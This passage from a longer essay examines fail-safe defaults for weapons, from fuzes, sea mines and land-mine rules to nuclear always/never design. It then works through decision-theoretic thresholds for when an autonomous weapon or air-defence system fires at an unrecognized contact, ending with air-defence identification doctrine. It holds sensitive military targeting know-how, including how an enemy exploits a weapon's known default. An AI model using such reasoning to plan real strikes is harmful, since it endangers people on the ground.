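Weapons designers have built fail-safe parts for decades. A *safety and arming device* is the part of a fuze that keeps a warhead from exploding until it has sensed a real launch. *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999), a guide for US Navy engineers, defines a fail-safe fuze as one that does not function when its components fail. Designers look for arming signals that occur nowhere else in the munition's life, such as the acceleration of launch, and may require them in a fixed order within a short time. If the device senses anything else, the warhead stays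 unarmed. The Navy had put more than 175,000 devices from one such family into service since 1957 without a safety failure.

A fuze already has a very cautious default for unrecognized inputs, which is to stay unarmed. If a fuze correctly senses that conditions are wrong for arming and stays safe after launch, Fowler calls the result a "dudded munition", but the fuze itself is not a dud because it worked as designed. A munition that flies past an unfamiliar truck could be described in the same way, although the troops counting on it may still be left without the strike they needed.

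This caution can make a device less reliable. Fowler requires no more than one safety failure in a million opportunities and a reliability of up to 99.5 per cent. A reliability of 99.5 per cent allows one failure to work in 200, which is 5,000 times the rate allowed for safety failures. Fowler adds that making such a device safer does not normally make it more reliable.

The US military's standard for fuze safety, MIL-STD-1316, also normally does not apply to the part of a fuze that detects the target. A designer can prove to a safety board that a warhead will not arm in its crate or under an aircraft's wing. But after launch, software that the standard was not written to cover determines whether the armed warhead dives on a radar or on a satellite van.

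### Mines and torpedoes

As early as 1907, governments agreed on fail-safe rules for some weapons that act without an operator. The *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* requires a drifting contact mine, which explodes when a ship touches it, to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless if it misses its target.

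None of these rules requires the weapon to recognize a ship, because a timer, a slack mooring cable or an exhausted motor is enough to disarm it. A disarmed mine is acceptable whichever ship comes along next, so the rules meet the strong condition as far as shipping is concerned. But they do nothing about an anchored mine that is working properly, which explodes on contact with any ship, whether a destroyer or a hospital ship. The convention addresses that danger by requiring navies to take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping, try to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time, and announce the danger zones when they stop watching the mines.

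The convention applies only if every state in a war is a party, and states without suitable mines promised only to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a US Naval War College article, concludes that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since it was signed, but that it has shaped customary law on sea mines. It also does not strictly cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetic field or sound without contact.

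The rules for land mines have numbers. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. It distinguishes between mechanisms that people often lump together:

- *Self-destruction* automatically destroys the mine.
- *Self-neutralization* automatically makes it inoperable but leaves it in one piece.
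- *Self-deactivation* makes it inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, has irreversibly run out.

Under the protocol, no more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, and with both mechanisms, no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same limits unless they are inside a fenced, marked and guarded area. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol sets no numerical limits and requires these mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". It does not cover anti-ship mines.

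Self-deactivation is the closest of these mechanisms to the railway signal, because the failure itself, a flat battery, makes the mine inoperable. Self-destruction needs a working timer and detonator, and it can kill a farmer who is standing beside the mine when the timer runs out. A deactivated mine still contains explosive, however, and a farmer who finds it cannot easily tell that it no longer works.

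Weapons makers promote electronic fuzes partly for this reason. Northrop Grumman's *Electronic Fuzes Advance Modern Weapon Systems* claims that an electronic fuze without power is as safe as on the day it left the factory, whereas a mechanical fuze, once armed, stays armed forever, even if it fails to detonate. The company's conclusion that electronic fuzes present no problem of unexploded ordnance goes too far, because the main charge can still burn, and people can dig it out and reuse it. But a fuze that becomes safe when it loses power is an improvement, and it would help when a loitering munition runs out of fuel and crashes with its warhead intact.

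All of these limits concern how long a weapon remains dangerous. A scattered mine can kill anyone who steps on it in its first 30 days and still comply with the protocol's rules on self-destruction.

### A missile in flight has to come down

A mine can deactivate where it lies, but a weapon in the air cannot simply do nothing, because it will fall. If a loitering munition's software shuts everything down while it is flying at an altitude of 1,000 metres and a speed of 50 metres per second, it falls for about 14 seconds and lands about 700 metres further on, ignoring air resistance and any gliding. Whether that is safe depends on what is there, which the munition may also fail to recognize.

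Test ranges use *flight termination* as a fail-safe default. If a missile leaves its planned corridor, a safety officer or an onboard computer cuts its thrust or breaks it up with a small charge. This works well because the range staff have created a safe state in advance by calculating where the debris will fall and clearing the ground. Nobody clears the ground under a combat missile's route, so ending its flight early may not be safe. An enemy would also have a strong incentive to imitate a command that destroys the missile remotely.

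US fuze rules allow self-destruct features but don't require them in every weapon. *MIL-STD-1316E*, an older edition of the fuze standard, calls for one where a system's requirements make it applicable, and forbids it from operating until the weapon has launched and the proper arming delay has passed. The standard is stricter about torpedoes and sea mines, whose fuzes must *sterilize* the weapon (make it permanently unable to fire) after set events and times or when it can no longer function reliably. The last condition comes close to a rule for autonomous software, because it disables a weapon that is no longer reliable. But sterilizing a missile would be less safe than sterilizing a torpedo, which sinks, because the missile would still hit the ground at speed.

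Some munitions destroy themselves when they find no valid target. The Brimstone missile can search a set area and self-destruct if it finds no match there. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain target-seeking submunitions from its ban only if, among other things, each one can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. This default handles the unfamiliar truck well because a truck that matches nothing in the library is not treated as a target. Fragments still fall, but they usually pose far less danger to any one person than a warhead exploding on the truck.

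*Diverting* means steering the munition to a place that planners chose beforehand, such as a lake or an empty field. It adds a state to *R* only while the munition has enough fuel to get there. If the field is 10 kilometres away and the munition flies at 50 metres per second, the trip takes 200 seconds. With twenty minutes of fuel left, the munition can keep watching the truck and still divert later, but with three minutes left it can no longer reach the field. The software therefore has to turn the munition away while it still has fuel in reserve, even if the truck might have become recognizable a minute later.

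In the final dive the choice disappears faster. A munition that can accelerate sideways at *a* metres per second squared can shift its point of impact by roughly

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^2$$

in the last *t* seconds. With *a* at 20, about twice the acceleration of gravity, that is 90 metres from three seconds out and 10 metres from one second out. If an ambulance pulls up beside the target in the last second, the munition can miss it by 10 metres, which is well within reach of the fragments. It may still be able to withhold detonation. That would be much better for the people in the ambulance, though a heavy object would still hit the ground at high speed next to them.

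A defensive missile that misses its target can also kill people on the ground. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and Polish and NATO officials judged that it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that went astray during a Russian attack. Once a crew fires an interceptor, it has to consider where both missiles will land if the interceptor misses.

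### Always and never

Nuclear weapons show most clearly how two safety goals can conflict. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, requires that a weapon always detonate on its intended target when the President authorizes it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason. Engineers call this *always/never*. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of these weapons, adds in *Sandia's Nuclear Weapons Mission* that a weapon must lie dormant for up to 30 years yet be immediately available.

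"Never" is a safety goal. The handbook treats "always" only as a matter of reliability, but people who rely on deterrence also see it as protection, because an enemy that thinks the weapons might not work may attack. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, a blog post, reproduces a passage in which the political scientist Scott Sagan credits Peter Feaver with the phrase "always/never dilemma" and argues that governments have asked military commands "to do the impossible".

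Engineers design nuclear weapons not to detonate except in a deliberate, authorized use. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions. In an accident such as a fire or plane crash, the limit is one in a million per accident. To meet these limits, designers put the critical components behind a barrier with two independent electrical locks, called *stronglinks*. One opens only for a complex pattern of pulses that a person must enter and that the weapon cannot store, and a wrong pattern makes this lock seize in its safe position. The other opens only if the warhead senses its expected trajectory.

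*Weaklinks*, which sit near the locks, are parts that detonation requires but that fail early in a fire or crash. Heat intense enough to destroy a stronglink will destroy the weaklink first. As in the railway circuit, the accident removes something that the dangerous action needs.

The Department of Defense acknowledges that designers trade safety against performance and that not every warhead has every safety feature. A less sensitive explosive, for example, is heavier and bulkier. Sandia National Laboratories' documentary *Always/Never* covers the history of nuclear weapon safety. The National Security Archive reports in its account of the film that some military officials reacted with antagonism to a Sandia briefing on the safety of bomber weapons because they believed there was already "enough safety". The briefing took some years to affect the weapons in service.

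Designers could apply this approach to autonomous weapons by requiring several independent checks before an attack, but each added check would also make the weapon less likely to work when it should. Suppose each check passes with probability *r* when it should and with probability *f* when it shouldn't. With *n* checks, the weapon works when it should with probability $r^n$ and acts wrongly with probability $f^n$. The table uses illustrative figures to compare an engineered signal with a sensor that has to recognize a target.

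| Checks required | Engineered signal (*r* = 99.5%, *f* = 0.1%): works when it should | Acts when it shouldn't | Target sensor (*r* = 90%, *f* = 10%): works when it should | Acts when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 99.0% | 1 in 1 million | 81% | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 1 in 1 billion | 73% | 1 in 1,000 |

With an engineered signal, each extra check makes wrongful action a thousand times less likely and lowers reliability by half a percentage point. With the target sensor, it takes six checks to reduce the chance of wrongful action to one in a million, and the weapon then attacks only 53 per cent of its real targets. The engineered signal performs better because nuclear engineers invented a pattern that lightning and static electricity will almost never produce. Nobody designed radar trucks to look different from satellite vans, and the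 enemy may be trying to make them look the same.

The arithmetic also assumes that the two checks fail independently, which is hard to achieve. Fowler describes two electronic safety features that seem to respond to separate events, although a single stray voltage can satisfy both. A camera and an infrared sensor viewing the same truck through the same smoke have a similar problem. If one in ten false passes on the first sensor guarantees a false pass on the second, and the rest remain independent, the two checks let through about 1 non-target in 53 instead of 1 in 100.

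### Safe for whom

Whether a weapon has a fail-safe default depends on whose safety is being considered, so the table separates bystanders from the people the weapon is meant to protect. Its entries hold only if the software has noticed the problem and the fallback works.

| Weapon | State it can fall back to | Acceptable for bystanders? | Acceptable for those it defends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition before launch | Unarmed | Yes | Usually, if there is time to use another |
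| Torpedo that has missed | Inert on the seabed | Yes | Usually |
| Land mine in place | Deactivated | Yes, but often only after weeks | Only if they no longer need the barrier |
| Loitering munition, early in flight | Diverted to a surveyed empty area | Yes, if the area is still empty | Often, but the target survives |
| Missile in its last second | Undetonated impact at best | No | Varies |
| Gun or missile defence under attack | Holding fire | Usually | No |

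Many weapons do have a fail-safe default for bystanders, provided that designers build it in and the weapon uses it early enough. Holding fire also matters more for a weapon that can shoot repeatedly. A loitering munition can attack a wrong target only once, while a sentry gun can keep doing so until it runs out of ammunition. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, measures the damage a failing system can do by how hazardous its task is and how long it runs before a person can correct it. In the extreme case, an autonomous weapon goes on attacking the wrong targets until its magazine is empty, and others with the same fault may do so at the same time.

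Scharre calls a person who must approve each engagement a "natural fail-safe", because a semi-autonomous weapon stops and waits after each task. This holds for most attacks, where waiting is safe, but not for defense against an incoming missile. In 1987 the US frigate *Stark* did not fire at the two Iraqi missiles that hit it, and 37 of its crew died.

A default of holding fire can leave the people a weapon defends worse off than if they had no weapon, because they may have gone into danger relying on it. For example, a navy sends a warship with a Phalanx gun within range of enemy missiles partly because the ship has the gun. If the gun holds fire when a missile arrives, it is too late for the crew to stay out of range. Many attacks on radars are different. If the munition flies on without striking, the radar is still there, but commanders can keep their aircraft away from it, so they are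 no worse off than if they had no munition.

Around a defended city, the two columns of the table largely overlap, because civilians are at risk whether or not the battery fires on an unidentified object. Holding fire may let a missile hit an apartment block, while firing drops debris on the same neighbourhoods and endangers the passengers if the object is an airliner.

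## Choosing between holding fire and firing when both can kill

Even where both choices can kill, many people would give a weapon's software one simple instruction, which is never to fire at anything it does not recognize. The argument for this default has four premises:

- A wrongful shot is irreversible.
- The weapon can take a withheld shot later.
- Killing is worse than failing to prevent a death.
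- Uncertainty favours restraint.

Together, these arguments strongly support holding fire when a munition is circling over a truck it does not recognize, but they are much weaker for a weapon that stops incoming attacks.

### Irreversible harm and second chances

A wrongful shot is irreversible, but this favours holding fire only if the results of holding fire are reversible. They are not if the object turns out to be a missile and hits a ship. The deaths that result from holding fire are easy to overlook. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) lists the errors that an operator and a machine can make when either can veto an attack. If both overlook that an object is protected, the paper calls the result a protection failure. If either wrongly treats a legitimate target as protected, it lists only "Military objective not achieved" as the consequence. That is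 an adequate description of failing to attack a radar, but it leaves out the people killed when a missile hits a ship.

A supporter of restraint could reply that the ship has decoys, armour and perhaps other ships to protect it, while the passengers of an airliner have no protection. The ship's defences lower the expected harm from holding fire, but not to zero.

Whether a system that holds fire will get another chance to shoot depends partly on the weapon. A loitering munition can often pass over a truck again, but a ship's defensive system has at most 20 seconds to shoot down a missile that is 6 kilometres away and flying at 300 metres per second.

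A better reason for restraint, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin gives in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, is that a robot does not have to protect itself when it is unsure what it has found. Its designers can therefore replace "shoot first" with "first do no harm" and let the robot take risks to protect civilians. For example, a munition can fly lower to look more closely at a truck, and if people in the truck shoot it down, only the munition is lost.

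Holding fire works when only the machine is in danger, but Phalanx protects a crew. In *Duty and Doubt*, the philosopher Seth Lazar doubts that "first do no harm" settles much, even in medicine. He argues that the phrase is plausible only if it means doing no harm all things considered, given the information one ought to have. Read that way, it can permit firing, just as it can permit surgery.

### Killing and letting die

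Suppose a man who may be carrying a bomb walks towards a checkpoint. The bomb would kill ten people, while shooting him by mistake would kill one. If soldiers weigh only these harms, they may shoot him when the chance that he has a bomb exceeds one in eleven, even though at that threshold he is about 90 per cent likely to be a civilian.

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, objects to this kind of balancing because it ignores the moral difference between killing and letting die. Haque's minimum standard is instead that soldiers may not intentionally kill a person unless they reasonably believe that the person is a combatant. Above that minimum, the certainty they need depends on how much harm a mistake would do, with killing weighted more heavily than letting die. They must accept whatever risk to themselves is needed to reach that certainty, and hold their fire if they can't or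 won't.

For weapons aimed at people, this comes close to a default of holding fire, because nobody can form a reasonable belief about what a person is doing from software that cannot tell. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls the use of weapons against objects less fraught when the targets are platforms with nobody aboard, such as incoming missiles and unmanned vehicles. Debris from shooting down such an object can still kill someone, but that death would be unintended.

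*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, replaces reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, which in law ordinarily means more likely than not. It argues that giving killing extra weight on top of that standard counts the same consideration twice, and that even if it doesn't, the extra weight should be small because combatants owe special duties to each other. A small extra weight seems right for a ship's gun, since the crew sailed into danger relying on it.

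Lazar agrees that the duty not to harm is more demanding than the duty to aid, but rejects requiring a fixed level of certainty. Lazar (2018) argues in *In dubious battle* that a standard like the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal trials faces insurmountable obstacles. *Duty and Doubt* describes a related problem with rules that ignore improbable outcomes. If a rule ignores possibilities below 1 per cent, it counts a 3 per cent chance that the contact is an airliner. But if that chance is divided evenly among five airlines, each possibility falls below 1 per cent and the rule ignores them all.

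Lazar would instead put the moral difference into the weights. He holds that killing an innocent person is more wrongful the more likely the victim was to be innocent. Suppose the man at the checkpoint is 90 per cent likely to be a civilian, killing him counts ten times as much as an ordinary death, and the bomb could kill ten people. The weighted expected harm is then 0.9 × 10 = 9 for firing and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for holding fire, so the soldiers hold fire, as they would on Haque's view. But if the bomb could kill 200 people, the figure for holding fire would rise to 20 and the soldiers would shoot, whereas Haque's minimum stays the same however many lives are at stake.

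### Does uncertainty favour restraint?

Lazar gives a reason to think that ignorance weakens duties to rescue more than duties not to kill. Somewhere, a phone call could save a stranger who will otherwise die in the next five minutes, but nobody has a duty to make it because nobody knows whom to call. By contrast, someone who accidentally kills an innocent person has breached a duty to that person, even if nobody could have foreseen the danger.

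The comparison fits a warship less well than it fits a distant radar that might one day help shoot down some unknown aircrew. The warship's operators know exactly whom they are protecting and are unsure only whether the object is a threat.

Refusing to take any chance of killing an innocent person would also rule out far more than weapons. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) note that a ban on imposing risks on others would forbid much of ordinary life, and they compare autonomous weapons to bridges. Engineers build a bridge to a *tolerance level*, which is how reliable it must be, given its cost, its value, the harm if it fails and who would suffer that harm. A once-in-300-years flood may still destroy the bridge, and Simpson and Müller argue that this can be nobody's fault.

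Simpson and Müller's example of a malaria drug is closer to a weapon's default. One patient's hallucinations do not show that the drug is unacceptable, because regulators have to judge its effects across everyone who takes it. A default applies to every unfamiliar object a weapon meets, so a single terrible result does not prove that people chose it badly. Simpson and Müller ask whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly. Holding fire leaves the risk with the people under attack, while firing moves some of it to whoever is aboard the object or underneath it.

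### The threshold for firing

The choice depends on how likely the threat is and how much harm each error would do. Let *p* be the probability that the contact is a threat, *W* the harm of a wrongful shot, *M* the harm of an attack that nobody stops, and *q* the chance that a shot stops it. Here harm means expected deaths. Holding fire costs *M* if the contact is a threat. Firing costs *W* if it is harmless, and if it is a threat the attack still gets through with probability 1 − *q*:

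$$H_{\text{hold}} = pM, \qquad H_{\text{fire}} = (1-p)\,W + p\,(1-q)\,M$$

Firing has the lower expected harm when $(1-p)\,W < p\,q\,M$, or

$$p > \frac{W}{W + qM}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *W* to *qM*. If they are equal, the threshold is one half. If a wrongful shot does nine times as much harm as a good shot prevents, the threshold is 0.9.

Doctors have used this calculation for decades. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace it to Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 work on when to treat a patient who may be ill. It can justify acting on a low probability. In Rwanda, according to *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, the calculated threshold for starting tuberculosis treatment was 12 per cent, because the disease is dangerous and unnecessary treatment carries relatively little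 risk. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies similar reasoning to weapons, with a cut-off that depends on the values of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.

The table gives three cases with illustrative numbers.

| Contact | *W* | *M* | *q* | *qM* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown truck under a loitering munition | 8 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.94 |
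| Possible airliner near a warship | 290 | 40 | 80% | 32 | 0.90 |
| Small drone near a base | 0.1 | 4 | 75% | 3 | 0.03 |

The strike on the truck could kill eight people in and around it. Leaving a radar intact would lead to only one expected death, because it may never help to shoot anything down and commanders can route aircraft around it. The airliner carries 290 people, and an attack on the ship would kill 40. The small drone has nobody aboard, but firing at it has a one-in-ten chance of killing someone with debris or a stray round. If the drone carries explosives, it would kill four people at the base.

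Holding fire is a sensible default for the truck and the possible airliner, where firing lowers expected harm only if a threat is at least 90 per cent likely. It is a poor default for the small drone, because firing leads to fewer expected deaths (about 0.15, compared with 0.2 for holding fire) even if the drone is 95 per cent likely to be a hobbyist's.

People who think killing is worse than letting die can multiply *W* by a moral weight *λ*, which gives a threshold of $\lambda W / (\lambda W + qM)$. With a weight of 10, the threshold for the drone rises from 0.03 to 0.25. If the drone is 60 per cent likely to be a threat, holding fire is the better choice only if the weight exceeds 45. Someone who would hold fire at that probability must count one accidental killing as worse than 45 deaths the gun could have prevented, or reject this kind of weighing.

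The sum models harm and can't determine whether a shot is lawful, since a shot that lowers expected deaths can still be unlawful. The law also has its own presumption for cases of doubt. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) explains that lawyers judge commanders on the information reasonably available at the time, and that the mere possibility of hitting a civilian object does not make using an autonomous weapon unlawful. The sum also leaves out injuries, escalation and the lives of enemy soldiers, though a planner could add them.

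### Why the probability is hard to know

The threshold is useful only to someone who knows *p*, and an unrecognized input makes *p* very hard to estimate. Let *x* be what the sensors report and $\pi$ the share of threats among all contacts in the area. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{P(x \mid \text{threat})}{P(x \mid \text{harmless})}$$

The last fraction is how many times more often threats look like this than harmless objects do. Engineers can estimate it from test images for a familiar radar, but not for a truck that resembles nothing in their data, because they have no similar images of threats or harmless objects to count.

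Unfamiliarity might be evidence of whether an object is a threat, but it is hard to know in which direction. Strange-looking vehicles are more likely to be threats if the enemy has just fielded new equipment, and less likely if villagers have been turning pickups into ambulances. Suppose one contact in ten is a threat, and strange shapes are somewhere between 0.2 and 13.5 times as common among threats as among harmless objects. Then *p*, the probability that a strange-looking contact is a threat, could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.6.

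The share of threats is also uncertain, and an army's own records may not help estimate it. Just Security cites an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, who found that one in five coalition air strikes in northern Iraq killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged.

A classifier's confidence score is no substitute for *p*. If a munition's classifier knows only radars, their combined share is always 1, so a munition that treats this share as *p* will clear any threshold. Dominitz and Manski use the term "plug-in prediction" for acting as if an estimate were accurate, and show that a threshold that is ideal for a correct model can be a bad one for a wrong model. An inaccurate estimate leads to the wrong choice only if it and the true probability lie on opposite sides of the threshold. If the threshold is above 0.6, a munition that estimates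 *p* for the truck at 0.6 when the truth is 0.1 will still correctly hold fire.

### Deciding with a range

If *p* is somewhere between 0.02 and 0.6, the munition should hold fire over the truck because the whole range lies below the threshold of 0.94. Holding fire is also right for the possible airliner, whose threshold is 0.90. Neither decision requires a single value of *p*. The drone's threshold of 0.03 lies inside the range, so comparing expected harm does not settle that case.

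*Minimax regret* is one rule for such cases. Regret is the extra expected harm that a choice causes compared with the choice one would have made knowing *p*. Writing *t* for the threshold, holding fire has its largest regret at the top of the range and firing at the bottom:

$$R_{\text{hold}} = (W + qM)(p_{\max} - t), \qquad R_{\text{fire}} = (W + qM)(t - p_{\min})$$

Minimax regret picks the choice with the smaller maximum regret. This means firing if the midpoint of the range is above the threshold. Dominitz and Manski credit this result to earlier work by Manski. Here the midpoint is 0.31. The table adds two variations: a ship on which an attack would kill 300 people instead of 40, and a drone above a busy street where a wrongful shot would kill two people on average.

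| Case | Threshold | Largest regret from holding | Largest regret from firing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.94 | 0 | 7.8 | Hold, for any *p* in the range |
| Airliner, 40 at risk on the ship | 0.90 | 0 | 284 | Hold, for any *p* in the range |
| Airliner, 300 at risk on the ship | 0.55 | 28 | 279 | Depends on *p*; minimax regret holds |
| Drone, few people below | 0.03 | 1.76 | 0.04 | Depends on *p*; minimax regret fires |
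| Drone, busy street below | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.9 | Depends on *p*; minimax regret holds |

In the last two rows, the drone looks the same to the sensors, but the answer changes because the ground below is different. Planners can often map that ground in advance, even when they can't predict what will fly over it.

Planners could instead use maximin, which means choosing the option with the less terrible worst case. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes how maximin can disagree with minimax regret. The two rules disagree about the busy street. Holding fire leads to at most 2.4 expected deaths (when *p* is 0.6) and firing leads to at most 1.98 (when *p* is 0.02), so planners using maximin would choose to fire. But this compares holding fire at a likely attacker with firing at a likely toy, which are different situations. Minimax regret compares the two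 choices at the same value of *p*, and seems the better rule for a weapon.

The decision still depends heavily on who sets the range. If an intelligence officer raises the upper end from 0.6 to 0.9, the midpoint becomes 0.46 and the gun fires over the busy street. If planners claim no knowledge and use a range from 0 to 1, the midpoint is 0.5 and the gun fires whenever *qM* exceeds *W*. So a planner who admits to knowing less can end up with a gun that fires more readily.

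The problem is deeper if the truck is something nobody put on the list of possibilities. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) adds a "none of the above" state, with a weight between 0 and 1 for how seriously to take it and bounds on how much better or worse each action could turn out there. At a *p* of 0.6, holding fire leads to 2.9 fewer expected deaths than firing. Suppose "none of the above" has a weight of 0.3, and firing could save at most five lives in that state. That state then adds at most 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 in favour of firing, so holding fire remains the better choice. If firing could save anywhere from no lives to 20, the state could add up to 6, which is more than 2.9, and the calculation no longer shows which option is better.

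Under the same framework, the precautionary principle favours restraint when holding fire has well-understood consequences and firing could go wrong in unexpected ways. A munition that can fly on and leave the truck alone comes fairly close to meeting this condition, but a ship facing an unfamiliar object does not, because the object could be a new kind of missile.

### Waiting until the deadline

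A weapon system can check a target again before firing if there is time. Suppose a warship's crew thinks an approaching aircraft is 95 per cent likely to be an attacker, which is above the 90 per cent threshold for firing, and 5 per cent likely to be an airliner carrying 290 passengers. Firing at once would kill 0.05 × 290 = 14.5 passengers on average. Suppose also that a radio call or a better view would identify 80 per cent of airliners and never mistake an attacker for one. If the crew waits for this check and fires only if it doesn't identify an airliner, expected passenger deaths fall to 0.2 × 14.5 = 2.9.

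Waiting also reduces the chance of stopping a real attack. Let *c* be the chance that waiting clears a harmless contact, and let the chance of a successful shot fall from $q_0$ now to $q_1$ later. If the crew will fire unless it clears the contact, waiting is better when

$$(1-p)\,c\,W > p\,(q_0 - q_1)\,M$$

For the warship, the left side is 11.6 lives. With 40 people at risk on the ship and an 80 per cent chance of success at the start, waiting is worthwhile as long as the later shot still has about a 50 per cent chance. For the drone over nearly empty ground, with a *p* of 0.6 and an equally good second look, the left side is only 0.032 lives, so waiting is a mistake if it reduces the chance of success by more than about 1.3 percentage points.

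More information is valuable only if it could change the decision. If another pass over the truck can raise *p* to at most 0.8, the munition will hold fire either way, so the pass would waste fuel.

A system can wait for more information only until a deadline, after which waiting is the same as holding fire. If an aircraft is 30 kilometres away and approaching a ship at 200 metres per second, and the ship has to launch its interceptor before the aircraft is within 10 kilometres, the crew has 100 seconds to decide. A default of "wait and look again" therefore needs a second default for when time runs out. For the munition, time runs out when it needs its remaining fuel to reach a safe place to crash.

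### When the enemy learns the default

An enemy who learns the weapon's default can change *p*, which has so far been treated as independent of the weapon's behaviour, by disguising real radars or setting out junk. If jamming makes a weapon hold fire, the enemy will jam it. If the junk is near people's homes, the side that attacks it must also answer for the civilian deaths. The table gives illustrative harms to the side using the weapons, including the civilian deaths it causes, when the enemy wants that harm to be high.

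| Default | Enemy disguises real radars | Enemy puts junk near homes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 6 | 0 |
| Fire | 1 | 4 |

If the enemy knows that the weapons will hold fire, it disguises its radars and the harm is 6. If it knows that the weapons will fire, it puts out junk and the harm is 4. The side with the weapons can reduce this harm by making its choice unpredictable. If the weapons fire with probability *f*, the harm is $6 - 5f$ against disguised radars and $4f$ against junk. These are equal when *f* is two-thirds, and the harm is then about 2.7 whichever the enemy uses.

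Minimax regret can also lead to random firing, even without an opponent. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* describes how the rule splits cases between two options when splitting is allowed. Under this rule, the drone over the busy street would fire about a third of the time.

A commander would find it hard to explain to a bereaved family that the software had chosen at random whether to fire. Armies can get some of the same unpredictability by keeping the default secret or changing it between missions, at least until the enemy has watched enough attacks to work it out.

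The game also leaves out bystanders, such as the television crew and the villagers with the pickup ambulance, who did not choose their vehicles to exploit anyone's software. Suppose that firing at unfamiliar vehicles kills such people often enough to add more than 5 to both numbers in the "fire" row. Holding fire is then the better default whatever the enemy does, even though the enemy will respond by disguising every radar it has and the harm will be 6.

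## How air defence treats unidentified contacts, and what has gone wrong

For decades, air-defence crews have had written default rules for unfamiliar objects. Their radars constantly pick up *contacts*, and a crew may have only minutes to work out whether one is an airliner, a returning friendly jet or an attacker. Militaries therefore decide before a shift begins what evidence justifies each label and which labels a crew may fire on.

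### Identity categories

NATO's standard display symbols distinguish seven identities:

- *Pending*: nobody has evaluated the contact yet.
- *Unknown*: an operator or computer has evaluated it but could not identify it.
- *Friend*: it belongs to friendly forces.
- *Assumed friend*: its behaviour or origin suggests that it is friendly, but nothing confirms this.
- *Neutral*: it supports neither side, like most airliners.
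- *Suspect*: its behaviour or origin suggests that it may be hostile.
- *Hostile*: it belongs to the enemy or behaves as a threat.

*JP 3-01*, the US armed forces' doctrine for countering air and missile threats, advises planners to consider using fewer labels for contacts, because ships and aircraft on different data links may not all display the same ones. The confusion can lead to friendly fire.

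The best-known way to label a contact is *identification friend or foe* (IFF). A radar site sends a coded query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies in code. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be off or broken, or the equipment that sent the query may be faulty.

Crews can also identify a contact by whether it follows the rules of the airspace, such as set routes, heights and times. Under this *procedural identification*, they assume an aircraft is friendly as long as it keeps to the rules. If it breaks them and nothing else identifies it, they may assume it is hostile. They may also give one aircraft's label to others flying close to it, which *JP 3-01* calls "guilt by association".

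### Hold, tight and free

A *weapons control status* is an order that tells crews which contacts they may fire on. US forces use three:

| Contact | Weapons hold | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as hostile | Only in self-defence or on order | May fire | May fire |
| Unknown | Only in self-defence or on order | Only in self-defence | May fire |
| Identified as friendly | No | No | No |

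Weapons tight is the normal status. Suppose a battery's radar shows 100 contacts, of which 80 are friendly, 4 are hostile and 16 are unknown. Under weapons tight, the crew may fire only on the 4 hostile contacts. Under weapons free, it may fire on 20, because the unknown contacts are now included even though the crew has learned nothing new about them. A pilot with a broken transponder is therefore in far more danger under weapons free, since the crew may fire on any aircraft it has not identified as friendly.

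The reversal can still be sensible. If civil traffic has stopped and every friendly aircraft has landed, an unknown contact is much more likely to be an attacker, perhaps likely enough that firing does less expected harm than holding fire. Commanders may also declare a weapons-free zone around key government buildings while keeping other areas weapons tight. But read literally, weapons free covers any target that the crew has not positively identified as friendly, including airliners and assumed friends, so the rules of engagement have to protect those separately.

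The area air defence commander, who runs air defence for a whole theatre, sets the weapons control status and can delegate that authority to subordinates, according to the U.S. Air Force as far down as the tactical level. Different statuses can apply at the same time to different threats or neighbouring areas, for example tight for aircraft and free for ballistic missiles.

US forces generally announce a change in weapons control status by voice or text chat, not over the data links that carry radar tracks. A crew can act on a spoken order immediately, but an autonomous weapon would keep following the old status until someone entered the new one. The same problem arises when a unit loses all communications. Its commander takes full responsibility for firing, under the rules and status already in force, so a battery that was weapons free when its radios failed stays weapons free. *JP 3-01*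 calls this "autonomous operation", although people still make the decisions.

Weapons hold is different from two similar-sounding orders. *Cease fire* stops the firing sequence against one target but lets missiles already in flight continue. *Hold fire* is an emergency order to stop shooting altogether and, if technically possible, to keep missiles in flight from hitting anything.

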